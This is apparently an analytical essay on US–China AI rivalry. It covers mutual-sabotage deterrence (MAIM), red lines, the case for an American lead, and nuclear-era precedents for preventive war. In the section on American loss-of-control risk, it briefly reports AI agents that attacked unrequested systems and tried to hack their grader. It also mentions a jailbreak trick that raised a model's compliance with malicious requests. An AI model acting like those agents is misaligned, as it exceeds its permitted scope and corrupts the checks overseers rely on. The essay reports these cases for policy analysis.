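The answer on attribution is right on its own, but it fits badly with their proposal to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous warning would be hard to act on. If an American training run failed and nobody claimed responsibility, the US government would not know whether China or Russia had objected, or what would satisfy them. It might not even know that the failure was deliberate.

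### Would the threat deter anyone?

Critics doubt that MAIM is an equilibrium, meaning a situation that no state could improve for itself by changing its own behaviour. Suppose that a state would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if sabotage stopped it, both compared with never trying. Let p be the chance that sabotage stops the project. The state holds back if

pL > (1 − p)G

which is the same as p > G/(G + L). If success is worth 9 and a sabotaged project costs 1, sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time. If the attacker can raise the cost to 9, even odds are enough.

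Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary of March 2025, that L might be small. A state that gives up its project out of fear loses it just as surely as one that suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Abecassis makes a related point using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its attempt will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM begins as denial, but Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays without guaranteeing failure. He therefore thinks the attacker would have to add punishment by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. In the formula, that means raising L because p is too low. This might work, but it would make the threat much more dangerous to carry out.

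Delay may matter more than this objection implies. If sabotage delayed the American project by six months, it could eliminate most or all of the American lead without stopping the project. An American superintelligence that arrived alongside a Chinese one would be much less useful for dominating China, so G in the formula would shrink. But China would have to keep developing its own AI in the meantime, and Delaney thinks that sabotaging the American project while racing ahead would probably provoke the United States to escalate.

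Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. If rivals tied their threats to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, that state might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protecting its project that it could otherwise spend on research. And if it ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions before they had to decide whether to take drastic action. These are real benefits, but they come from managing a race that has already started, whereas MAIM was originally supposed to keep any state from making the attempt.

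Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could answer the threat of sabotage by promising massive retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review already allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Beijing believed such a promise, it might leave the American project alone, and the United States could go on racing. That outcome would also be an equilibrium. The logic of MAIM doesn't determine which equilibrium would result, because that depends on which government seems more willing to risk a war, and so each has a reason to appear reckless.

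MAIM might also speed up the race it is meant to restrain. Mazarr notes that a state able to finish its superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. A state that thought it was close would therefore want to hurry. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how a large enough first-mover advantage could tempt a government to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to get there first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond, but Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for them to do so.

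The threat of sabotage can restrain the two governments only if both believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state will hold back only if it thinks its rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. If American leaders assume that Chinese leaders see AI as an ordinary industry, they will not expect an attack and may provoke one by mistake.

### Where to draw the line

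Deterrence normally needs a red line, a stated threshold that is supposed to bring a response if crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but deny that a red line has to be precise. Their example is that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly says that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and is probably more cautious as a result.

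Both examples are sudden, and everyone notices a blackout or a fighter jet in the wrong airspace, even if they disagree about how serious it is. Automated research may arrive gradually. A government could hand over a little more of the work to AI each month without ever taking a step that seemed worth a confrontation, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. When an interviewer for Lawfare suggested that superintelligent ability in hacking or designing biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered that it would depend, which is probably true but would not help a Chinese official decide what to tell a laboratory.

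Talks between governments could make the line clearer over time, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, and inspections could show who was near it. They think states are unlikely to accept inspections without strong pressure, which the threat of sabotage would supply. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't see, yet it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it see one. To avoid this problem, Abecassis favours moving the red line back to things that are already visible, such as chip factories and very large data centres. States would then have to forgo a great deal of harmless and profitable AI along with the dangerous kind.

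### Making preventive attack normal

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would commit both sides to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Each would watch the other's AI laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that governments will fear a rival's project and consider attacking it with or without a doctrine, and that declared escalation ladders and inspections would at least give those fears some structure.

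The reply is persuasive about motives, since Fearon's declining state needs no doctrine to see that its position is getting worse. It is less persuasive about norms. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently see training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to become more vigilant about superintelligence and more accepting of efforts to disrupt it. Such a norm would be hard to confine to superintelligence. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's ordinary military or commercial AI could claim that a recursion was under way, much as the United States claimed that Iraq had weapons programmes, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

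Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn that frequent small acts of sabotage could also escalate. In a later essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman writes that hacking a private company's servers or poisoning its data in peacetime could be a serious provocation, as could targeting its leading scientists. American AI companies still operate as ordinary businesses, even though their technology is of growing military importance. The United States has not said which of them it would treat as off limits, so an attacker could easily misjudge how it would react.

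The limited evidence from war games is more reassuring about escalation than about deterrence. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both continued at a slower pace, in what Abecassis calls a stable dynamic. No attack he has seen in these games, even with missiles, halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and players risk nothing by staying calm. Still, the games suggest that sabotage could become a routine problem for AI developers, as industrial espionage is now, without preventing superintelligence or starting a war.

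Sabotage could even cause one of the disasters MAIM is meant to prevent. Rehman warns that tampering with a very advanced AI system, for instance by feeding it corrupted data, might damage whatever keeps it behaving as its makers want. He is writing about systems connected to nuclear command, but the same could happen in a laboratory. An attacker trying to slow down a project might leave it running with its safeguards broken, and the victim might not notice. Rehman thinks nuclear powers might eventually agree, openly or tacitly, not to tamper with certain systems.

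Two of the RAND critics have since proposed the opposite approach of making AI industries better able to survive an attack. Mazarr combines this with promises of restraint, while Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify, but they do not claim it could last forever. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect it to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually allow advanced AI to run without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs without obvious targets. The threat would then weaken just as more countries gained access to the technology, so governments would have to reach an agreement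 while attacks on data centres could still hold back a project.

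## The view that losing the race is the greater danger

People who regard a Chinese victory as the worst outcome object to slowing both projects. China might cheat on an agreement, and if each country threatened to sabotage the other's project, China would have something like a veto over American AI. They would rather the United States won by a wide margin, and most of them think it can do so without provoking an attack.

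### What a victorious dictatorship could do

Two essays from 2024 gave the argument its usual form. In *Situational Awareness*, published that June, Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a military advantage as lopsided as the one in the Gulf War of 1991. In that war, an American-led coalition with far more modern weapons beat Iraq's large army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. A dictator who held such a lead might also never fall. Dictators depend on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes join coups or refuse to shoot. Robots that obeyed one man would do neither, and AI could search a whole population for signs of disloyalty.

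That October, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a plan to address this fear. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually do better by accepting the coalition's terms than by competing.

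The 2026 paper from Anthropic also stresses that AI could free a dictatorship from relying on human enforcers. It gives the early example of Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Its best example of danger abroad is Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April 2026. With it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

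This example specifies a capability and a victim, which talk of a Chinese "lead" often fails to do. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. Better models lead to better drones only after someone has found the minerals, built the factories and trained the units, and a lead on a benchmark may disappear with the next release. These are good questions, but China is strong in manufacturing, so if factories matter as much as models, it could do more with a small lead in AI than the United States could.

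Another reply to Amodei, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objects that authoritarian rule is an internal matter and does not make a country a threat to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. The objection weakens the simple inference from dictatorship to conquest, but it is less reassuring about Taiwan, which Beijing also regards as an internal matter. Fearon's reasoning also implies that any state with overwhelming power has an incentive to press its advantage, whatever its form of government.

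The argument about obedient robots applies to the United States too, since a president who controlled the world's only superintelligence would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers or civil servants. Amodei accepted much of this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He wrote that because powerful AI tools need so few people to operate them, a government might use them to get around the safeguards that normally stop a democracy's army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, but such a ban works only if courts and officials can enforce it against whoever controls the AI. A coalition in which several democracies had the technology themselves might be a better safeguard. At present, though, nearly all the leading laboratories outside China are American, so the coalition's lead would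 in practice be an American one.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund named after his essay. Amodei has continued to develop the argument publicly, and his company, Anthropic, has pressed it on Congress. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to extend the American lead. He most wanted senators to remember his point about access to advanced chips.

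Anthropic thinks the United States could lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington stops chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and distillation. That lead would allow more time for safety work. When rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. The lead would also give China more reason to negotiate with the United States about AI safety. Outside the laboratories, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the lead over China, for the same two reasons.

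A Chinese victory might also be more dangerous because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluations. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But the test measured resistance to misuse, and a model that resists misuse could still escape its makers' control.

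The American record on loss of control gives less reason for confidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Yet the same essay claims, in a passage Bauschard quotes, that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing".

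In the September essay, Amodei changed his view of what to do with a lead. He had concluded that AI was improving much faster because AI was now helping to build it, and that companies had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democracies would then agree on standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

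Amodei thinks even an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the danger. But according to Bauschard, he also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. The lead in public models is about three months, though longer estimates range from seven to nine months. A slowdown by democracies alone could therefore provide only part of the time he wants. Getting the rest would require a much wider lead or China's agreement to slow down as well.

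If the United States were 18 months ahead of China and used 12 of those months for safety research, it would have a six-month lead left for deterrence and bargaining. Supporters of a wide lead tend to list time for safety research, deterrence and leverage as if each came with the full 18 months.

Leverage may also be worth less than it seems. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept any agreement to slow down that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must use the threat of "throttling" trade to get a deal that binds both sides. On that account, a lead helps in negotiations only if the United States is willing to give some of it up.

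Beijing first responded to Amodei's September essay with a condemnation from its commerce ministry, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The essay had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. China was always likely to react this way to a proposal for cooperation that begins by cutting off its chips, even if the chip controls are a good idea.

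### What Washington says it is racing for

The US government has adopted the language of the race, though not always Aschenbrenner's reasons for it. The clearest official call for AGI came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The commission asked Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI companies and to have the Pentagon give their supplies its highest priority rating.

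The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for less regulation, more data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to friendly countries. The plan says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That prize is fairly ordinary, and a country could win it without threatening its rival's survival, much as the United States came to dominate computer operating systems.

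President Trump's statements in 2026 are harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues quote his promise that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". On 29 September, six American technology companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on the same day he ordered the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order may be only branding, but it will make it harder for a foreign analyst to tell whether money in an American budget is for a tax chatbot or a bid for supremacy.

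During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By 2 October, however, President Trump had rejected appeals for the two countries to work together on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Whether China would wait

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, and calls a neck-and-neck race destabilizing. In the bargaining model, the danger comes before a large shift in power is complete. The plan, which its supporters have announced publicly, would widen a lead of a few months to one or two years by 2028. A secure lead might deter China, but until the lead was secure, China would have a reason to act and a rough deadline. Bauschard says such a lead could suggest to Beijing that its time to act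 was running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were nearing AGI might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI effort itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise argues that Washington's winner-takes-all thinking raises the risk of war, possibly over Taiwan.

The faster AI improves, the stronger China's reason for preventive war would be. If capability doubled every year, a 12-month lead would make American AI twice as capable as Chinese AI, which China could probably tolerate. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make American AI about 4,000 times as capable. Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds into better algorithms and then into a durable lead in AI. China should find this argument more alarming the more it persuades Americans.

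Aschenbrenner proposed that once it became clear the United States would win, it should offer China a deal that included a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in China's internal affairs. He hoped this would prevent a desperate last attempt at sabotage. But the guarantee is subject to the commitment problem. China could more easily trust an offer made earlier, while it could still respond if the United States broke its word, but such an offer would give up some of the bargaining power that the lead was supposed to create.

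Aschenbrenner also wanted laboratories guarded well enough that sabotage would probably fail, though Katzke and Futerman's worry about China losing its ability to spy applies here too.

Other supporters point out that nuclear powers do not launch wars of choice against each other. This is a serious answer to the fear of a missile strike, but a weaker one to the fear of a cyberattack. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that losing would be catastrophic. If American nuclear weapons would stop China from bombing a data centre in Virginia, they might also stop a China with superintelligence from dominating the United States. Supporters could reply that nuclear deterrence will work until somebody's AI defeats it. That is consistent, but China would then have to act before that happened, as Katzke and Futerman argue.

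### Speed as a way out of ambiguity

Sarah Kreps also favours a fast advance, but for reasons that have little to do with winning. She sees the ambiguous period before AGI as the main danger and argues that a fast, visible advance would shorten it. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

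AGI might then make crises less dangerous. Kreps imagines systems that could model the economic effects of sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade or the chance that a proxy conflict would escalate. Each government would build its own system, but all would use common methods to test assumptions and present results. Rivals might then at least agree on where a particular move would lead.

Kreps makes two important assumptions. The first is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so her worry is about decades of uncertainty. Brundage, writing in the same collection, expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and feared that competition at that pace would lead companies to cut corners on safety. If he is roughly right about timing, the uncertainty that Kreps wants to escape will not last long anyway.

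The second assumption is that governments can follow each other's progress from published test results, the scale of computing and similar signs. Kreps concedes that this could fail because code is easier to hide than missiles, a country that is more open than its rival may be at a disadvantage, and China might prefer secrecy. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching energy use.

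Faster progress makes that job harder. If an intelligence service always learns about a rival's progress three months late, it misses far more when capability doubles every month than when it doubles every year. A fast advance is clearer than a slow one only if monitoring speeds up as much as AI progress does. The Cold War precedent offers little support for racing either. Relations became safer after 1962 mostly because of better satellite observation, direct communication and missiles that could survive a first strike, and the superpowers did not get those by racing through an ambiguous period.

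Kreps's argument is hard to use in support of winning the race first. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, and she welcomes the Action Plan's support for open models because outsiders can inspect them. A country trying to build a two-year lead, though, would have to keep its best work secret.

### Is China racing?

Leavy (2026) states the most common objection to slowing down in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If China is moving as fast as it can, it gains every month the United States gives up. But if China would slow down once the United States did, or is pursuing a different goal, then racing creates the contest the United States is trying to win. Russia matters little here because it could not use the time to overtake anyone.

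China's ambitions in AI are well documented. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic adds that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and that its military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and eventually surpass American forces. The Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

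Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. They also work hard to get chips. Anthropic cites an American prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers allegedly diverted to China, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

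The Chinese government's own priorities look different. Its "AI+" policy of August 2025 sets targets for AI adoption, including 90 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030, but none for reaching AGI. That year, Chinese regulators also discouraged technology companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to buy. A government that expected the race to be decided within a few years would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about building its own chip industry, which makes sense in a contest lasting decades.

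Much of the case that China is racing comes from people and companies with something to gain from it. Anthropic wants to cut off the supply of chips to Chinese laboratories that compete with it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology executives spread the idea, for example through a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. A commercial motive does not make the claim false, and Chinese officials have an equally clear motive to say that export controls are futile and that China wants only cooperation.

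The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are racing and that the Chinese government, so far, is mostly not. But the shortage of chips makes the government's intentions hard to judge. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the hardware might also promote adoption and invest in factories while it waited. Pooling the country's scarce chips in one national project, as the American commission proposed for the United States, would be stronger evidence that the government is racing. As of late 2026, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are still competing with one another for chips.

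## The view that preventive war is unlikely, and the historical record

A government that is not racing for AGI has little reason to start a war over who gets there first, and even one that is racing might decide that an attack is not worth the risk. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper for RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. Contrary to most of the literature, they think that if a state does go to war, it is more likely to be protecting its own monopoly on AGI than trying to stop a rival from getting one.

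### What a government would weigh

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive war using four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. The first variable is the expected shift in power. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect these gains to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a trailing state has time to catch up.

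The other three are whether a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by launching it, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once it was stronger, even if it never used force.

To choose war, a government would have to be very pessimistic about the rival and fairly optimistic about its own attack. This combination is unusual, partly because the attacks most likely to work are also the most dangerous. A single cyberattack might stay secret, but American AI development is spread over several companies and many sites, and would probably recover. A missile attack large enough to do lasting damage would leave no doubt about who launched it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously and that crippling the industry would take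 more than a few small strikes with low casualties.

Mueller also gives reasons why Chinese leaders might not want to attack. They might prefer to wait until the Americans reach AGI, then copy the research and put it to better use. Sabotage would interrupt the work they planned to copy. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory.

Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. This somewhat eases the fear that a malfunction or a misread signal could start one, but leaders can still choose war deliberately and be wrong. He blames most major wars on clever leaders who had reasonably good information and made poor decisions. Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger United States in 1941 because their situation seemed desperate, and he finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive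 defeat in the AI race would feel much the same way.

He is also confident in deterrence partly because he does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that economies and armies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. If AGI arrived sooner and were absorbed faster, leaders would face a greater threat with less time to consider their response.

In his earlier RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. Clark warns that the better people who advise governments explain how much AGI might change, the more reason they give leaders to attack.

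### Why the leader might be the attacker

Most writers on the subject imagine the trailing state attacking the leader before the leader reaches AGI. In the bargaining model, however, a state with the only AGI is also a declining power, because its advantage will shrink when someone else builds one.

Burdette and Demelash's four variables help explain why a state that already has AGI might be more willing to fight. Before AGI exists, a government has to guess when it will arrive and how much it will matter, but a government that has it can see what it does. That government might also expect an attack to work better and do it less harm, since its AI could look for weaknesses in the rival's networks while defending its own, help that a trailing state would not have.

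The length of the lead matters too. Suppose a raid sets its victim back six months. If the leader is 18 months ahead, a raid by the trailing state would still leave the leader with a year's monopoly. If the leader is only three months ahead, the same raid would put the trailing state in front, but the monopoly it feared would have lasted only three months anyway. So a raid helps the trailing state least when it has the most to fear, unless AI is improving so fast that three months could be decisive. The leader could use one raid to extend an 18-month monopoly to two years, and could then carry out another.

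Mueller makes a point that favours the older picture. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept an exchange of attacks that damaged both AI industries, because it has less to lose. He compares this to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. The leading state would find the same exchange much less attractive, so it should hesitate to start one.

A leader also has no reason to attack unless it would be worse off if a rival built AGI too. If the leader's advantage were compounding, the rival could build AGI and still fall further behind every month. The leader might then choose not to attack, although even a system no better than human experts could help the rival protect its missiles or design a pathogen. A preventive attack makes most sense if AGI is very valuable to a state that has it alone and much less valuable once a second state has it.

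On this view, the United States is the more likely attacker while it leads. American writers have paid much more attention to how China might react to an American lead than to what a president might do about a Chinese laboratory three months from matching an American AGI. Stokes, writing for CNAS, discussed strikes in a scenario where China was ahead, which Burdette and Demelash would consider the less likely case. If China reached AGI first, its leaders would have the monopoly to protect. Russia would be an unlikely target for either country because it has no leading project to attack.

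The leader might instead cooperate with other states to keep AGI from spreading. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race as a series of games and finds that the players may have reason to cooperate in this way when risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up over time. Such an arrangement would suit two states that both had AGI, as the United States and the Soviet Union both came to want fewer nuclear powers, but a state still trying to become the second with AGI would be harder to persuade.

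The revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks rather than preventive wars, but it still calls only war improbable. A state could carry out a raid that never became a war, and might be more willing to do so for that reason.

### Responses short of war

Mueller defines preventive attacks broadly, to include cyberattacks and similar methods as well as armed force. The targets might be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, laboratories, the AI models themselves, or people, from researchers to investors. The methods range from missile strikes and assassinations to sabotage so subtle that the victim might mistake it for a malfunction.

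Some of these methods involve no violence. A state could threaten its rival, bribe the rival's engineers or spread disinformation about a project to frighten off investors. Mueller excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition, so he would presumably not count export controls. But American chip controls are also meant to slow a rival, and a state that can do this through export controls has less need to damage its rival's projects.

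Mueller sorts attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can trace them. An attacker who expects to remain hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, but attacks small enough to hide usually achieve less. A government that found secret sabotage inadequate would have to choose between acting more visibly and accepting the rival's progress.

Governments have faced that choice many times with nuclear weapons, the best available precedent for a technology that could shift the balance of power.

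### When governments decided against attacking

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that the United States should destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances that began to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. President Harry Truman did neither. His advisers also overestimated how much time they had. Less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953.

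The American nuclear monopoly had limited military value. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs and knew little about where the Soviet nuclear facilities were. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy completed in April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because atomic bombing alone was unlikely to make Moscow surrender. It also predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

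The idea persisted. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bomb sites in a week. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found that such thinking was surprisingly common among officials and officers of the time, who could see that American nuclear superiority would not last. Around the end of 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war.

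The American nuclear monopoly is the closest historical parallel to the situation that most worries Burdette and Demelash, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. But the Americans held back partly because a war would have been long and costly and might not have worked. A government that thought AGI would let it win quickly would not have that reason for restraint.

In 1963 the United States had many thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. President John F. Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also discussed air strikes and raids by commandos from Taiwan, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), a history based on declassified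 records.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify actions that would do great political damage or carry high military risks. The United States would still be far stronger, so China would have strong reasons not to use the weapon. An attack would probably only delay the programme, and American analysts were not sure they had found all of it. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They were willing to reconsider if a war broke out for some other reason.

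China tested its bomb on 16 October, sooner than American intelligence had predicted. The bomb contained enriched uranium instead of the plutonium that analysts had expected. The advisers had been right to worry that they did not understand the target.

China's next confrontation of this kind was with the Soviet Union. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on an island in the Ussuri River, and months of border clashes followed. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb but had few means of delivering one. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear facilities. American officials made it known that they opposed the idea.

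Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert. They also agreed to border talks that began that October. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that Moscow used the threat of attack mainly to get those talks. If he is right, an attack may never have been very close. Soviet leaders had good reasons not to attack, since they could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon and might have found themselves in a land war with the world's most populous country.

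North Korea, which did not test a nuclear bomb until 2006, deterred an American attack in 1994 largely with artillery. The Pentagon had prepared a plan to bomb the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and William Perry, the defence secretary, believed the bombing would work. But North Korea had thousands of guns and rockets near the border, many within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. The former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and by October North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme.

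### When governments attacked

Iraq was a much easier target in 1981. Saboteurs had blown up parts of its French-built reactor, Osirak, in a warehouse near Toulon in 1979, and in 1980 an Egyptian scientist working for the programme was murdered in his Paris hotel room. Many people suspect Israel of both. Neither act stopped the project, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it had begun operating.

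Prime Minister Menachem Begin was convinced that Saddam Hussein would use a bomb against Israel. He also wanted to act before the reactor contained radioactive fuel that an air raid could spread over Baghdad. Iraq was already fighting a war with Iran and did not retaliate. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, condemned the raid.

Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that the attack made the problem worse. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and international inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard to misuse. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons capability without a firm commitment. Afterwards Saddam put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium,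 which had made considerable progress by the Gulf War in 1991.

Nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, so the dispute is unlikely to end. But the two sides are partly measuring different things. The raid removed one possible route to a bomb, and seems to have made Saddam want a bomb more. A much larger war, fought over Kuwait, finally stopped him.

Iran's opponents have used most of the methods on Mueller's list. Stuxnet, a computer worm that analysts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010 by altering their speed. Iran replaced them within months. Assassins killed several of its nuclear scientists over the following decade. An agreement in 2015 limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018 and Iran gradually abandoned the limits.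 By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

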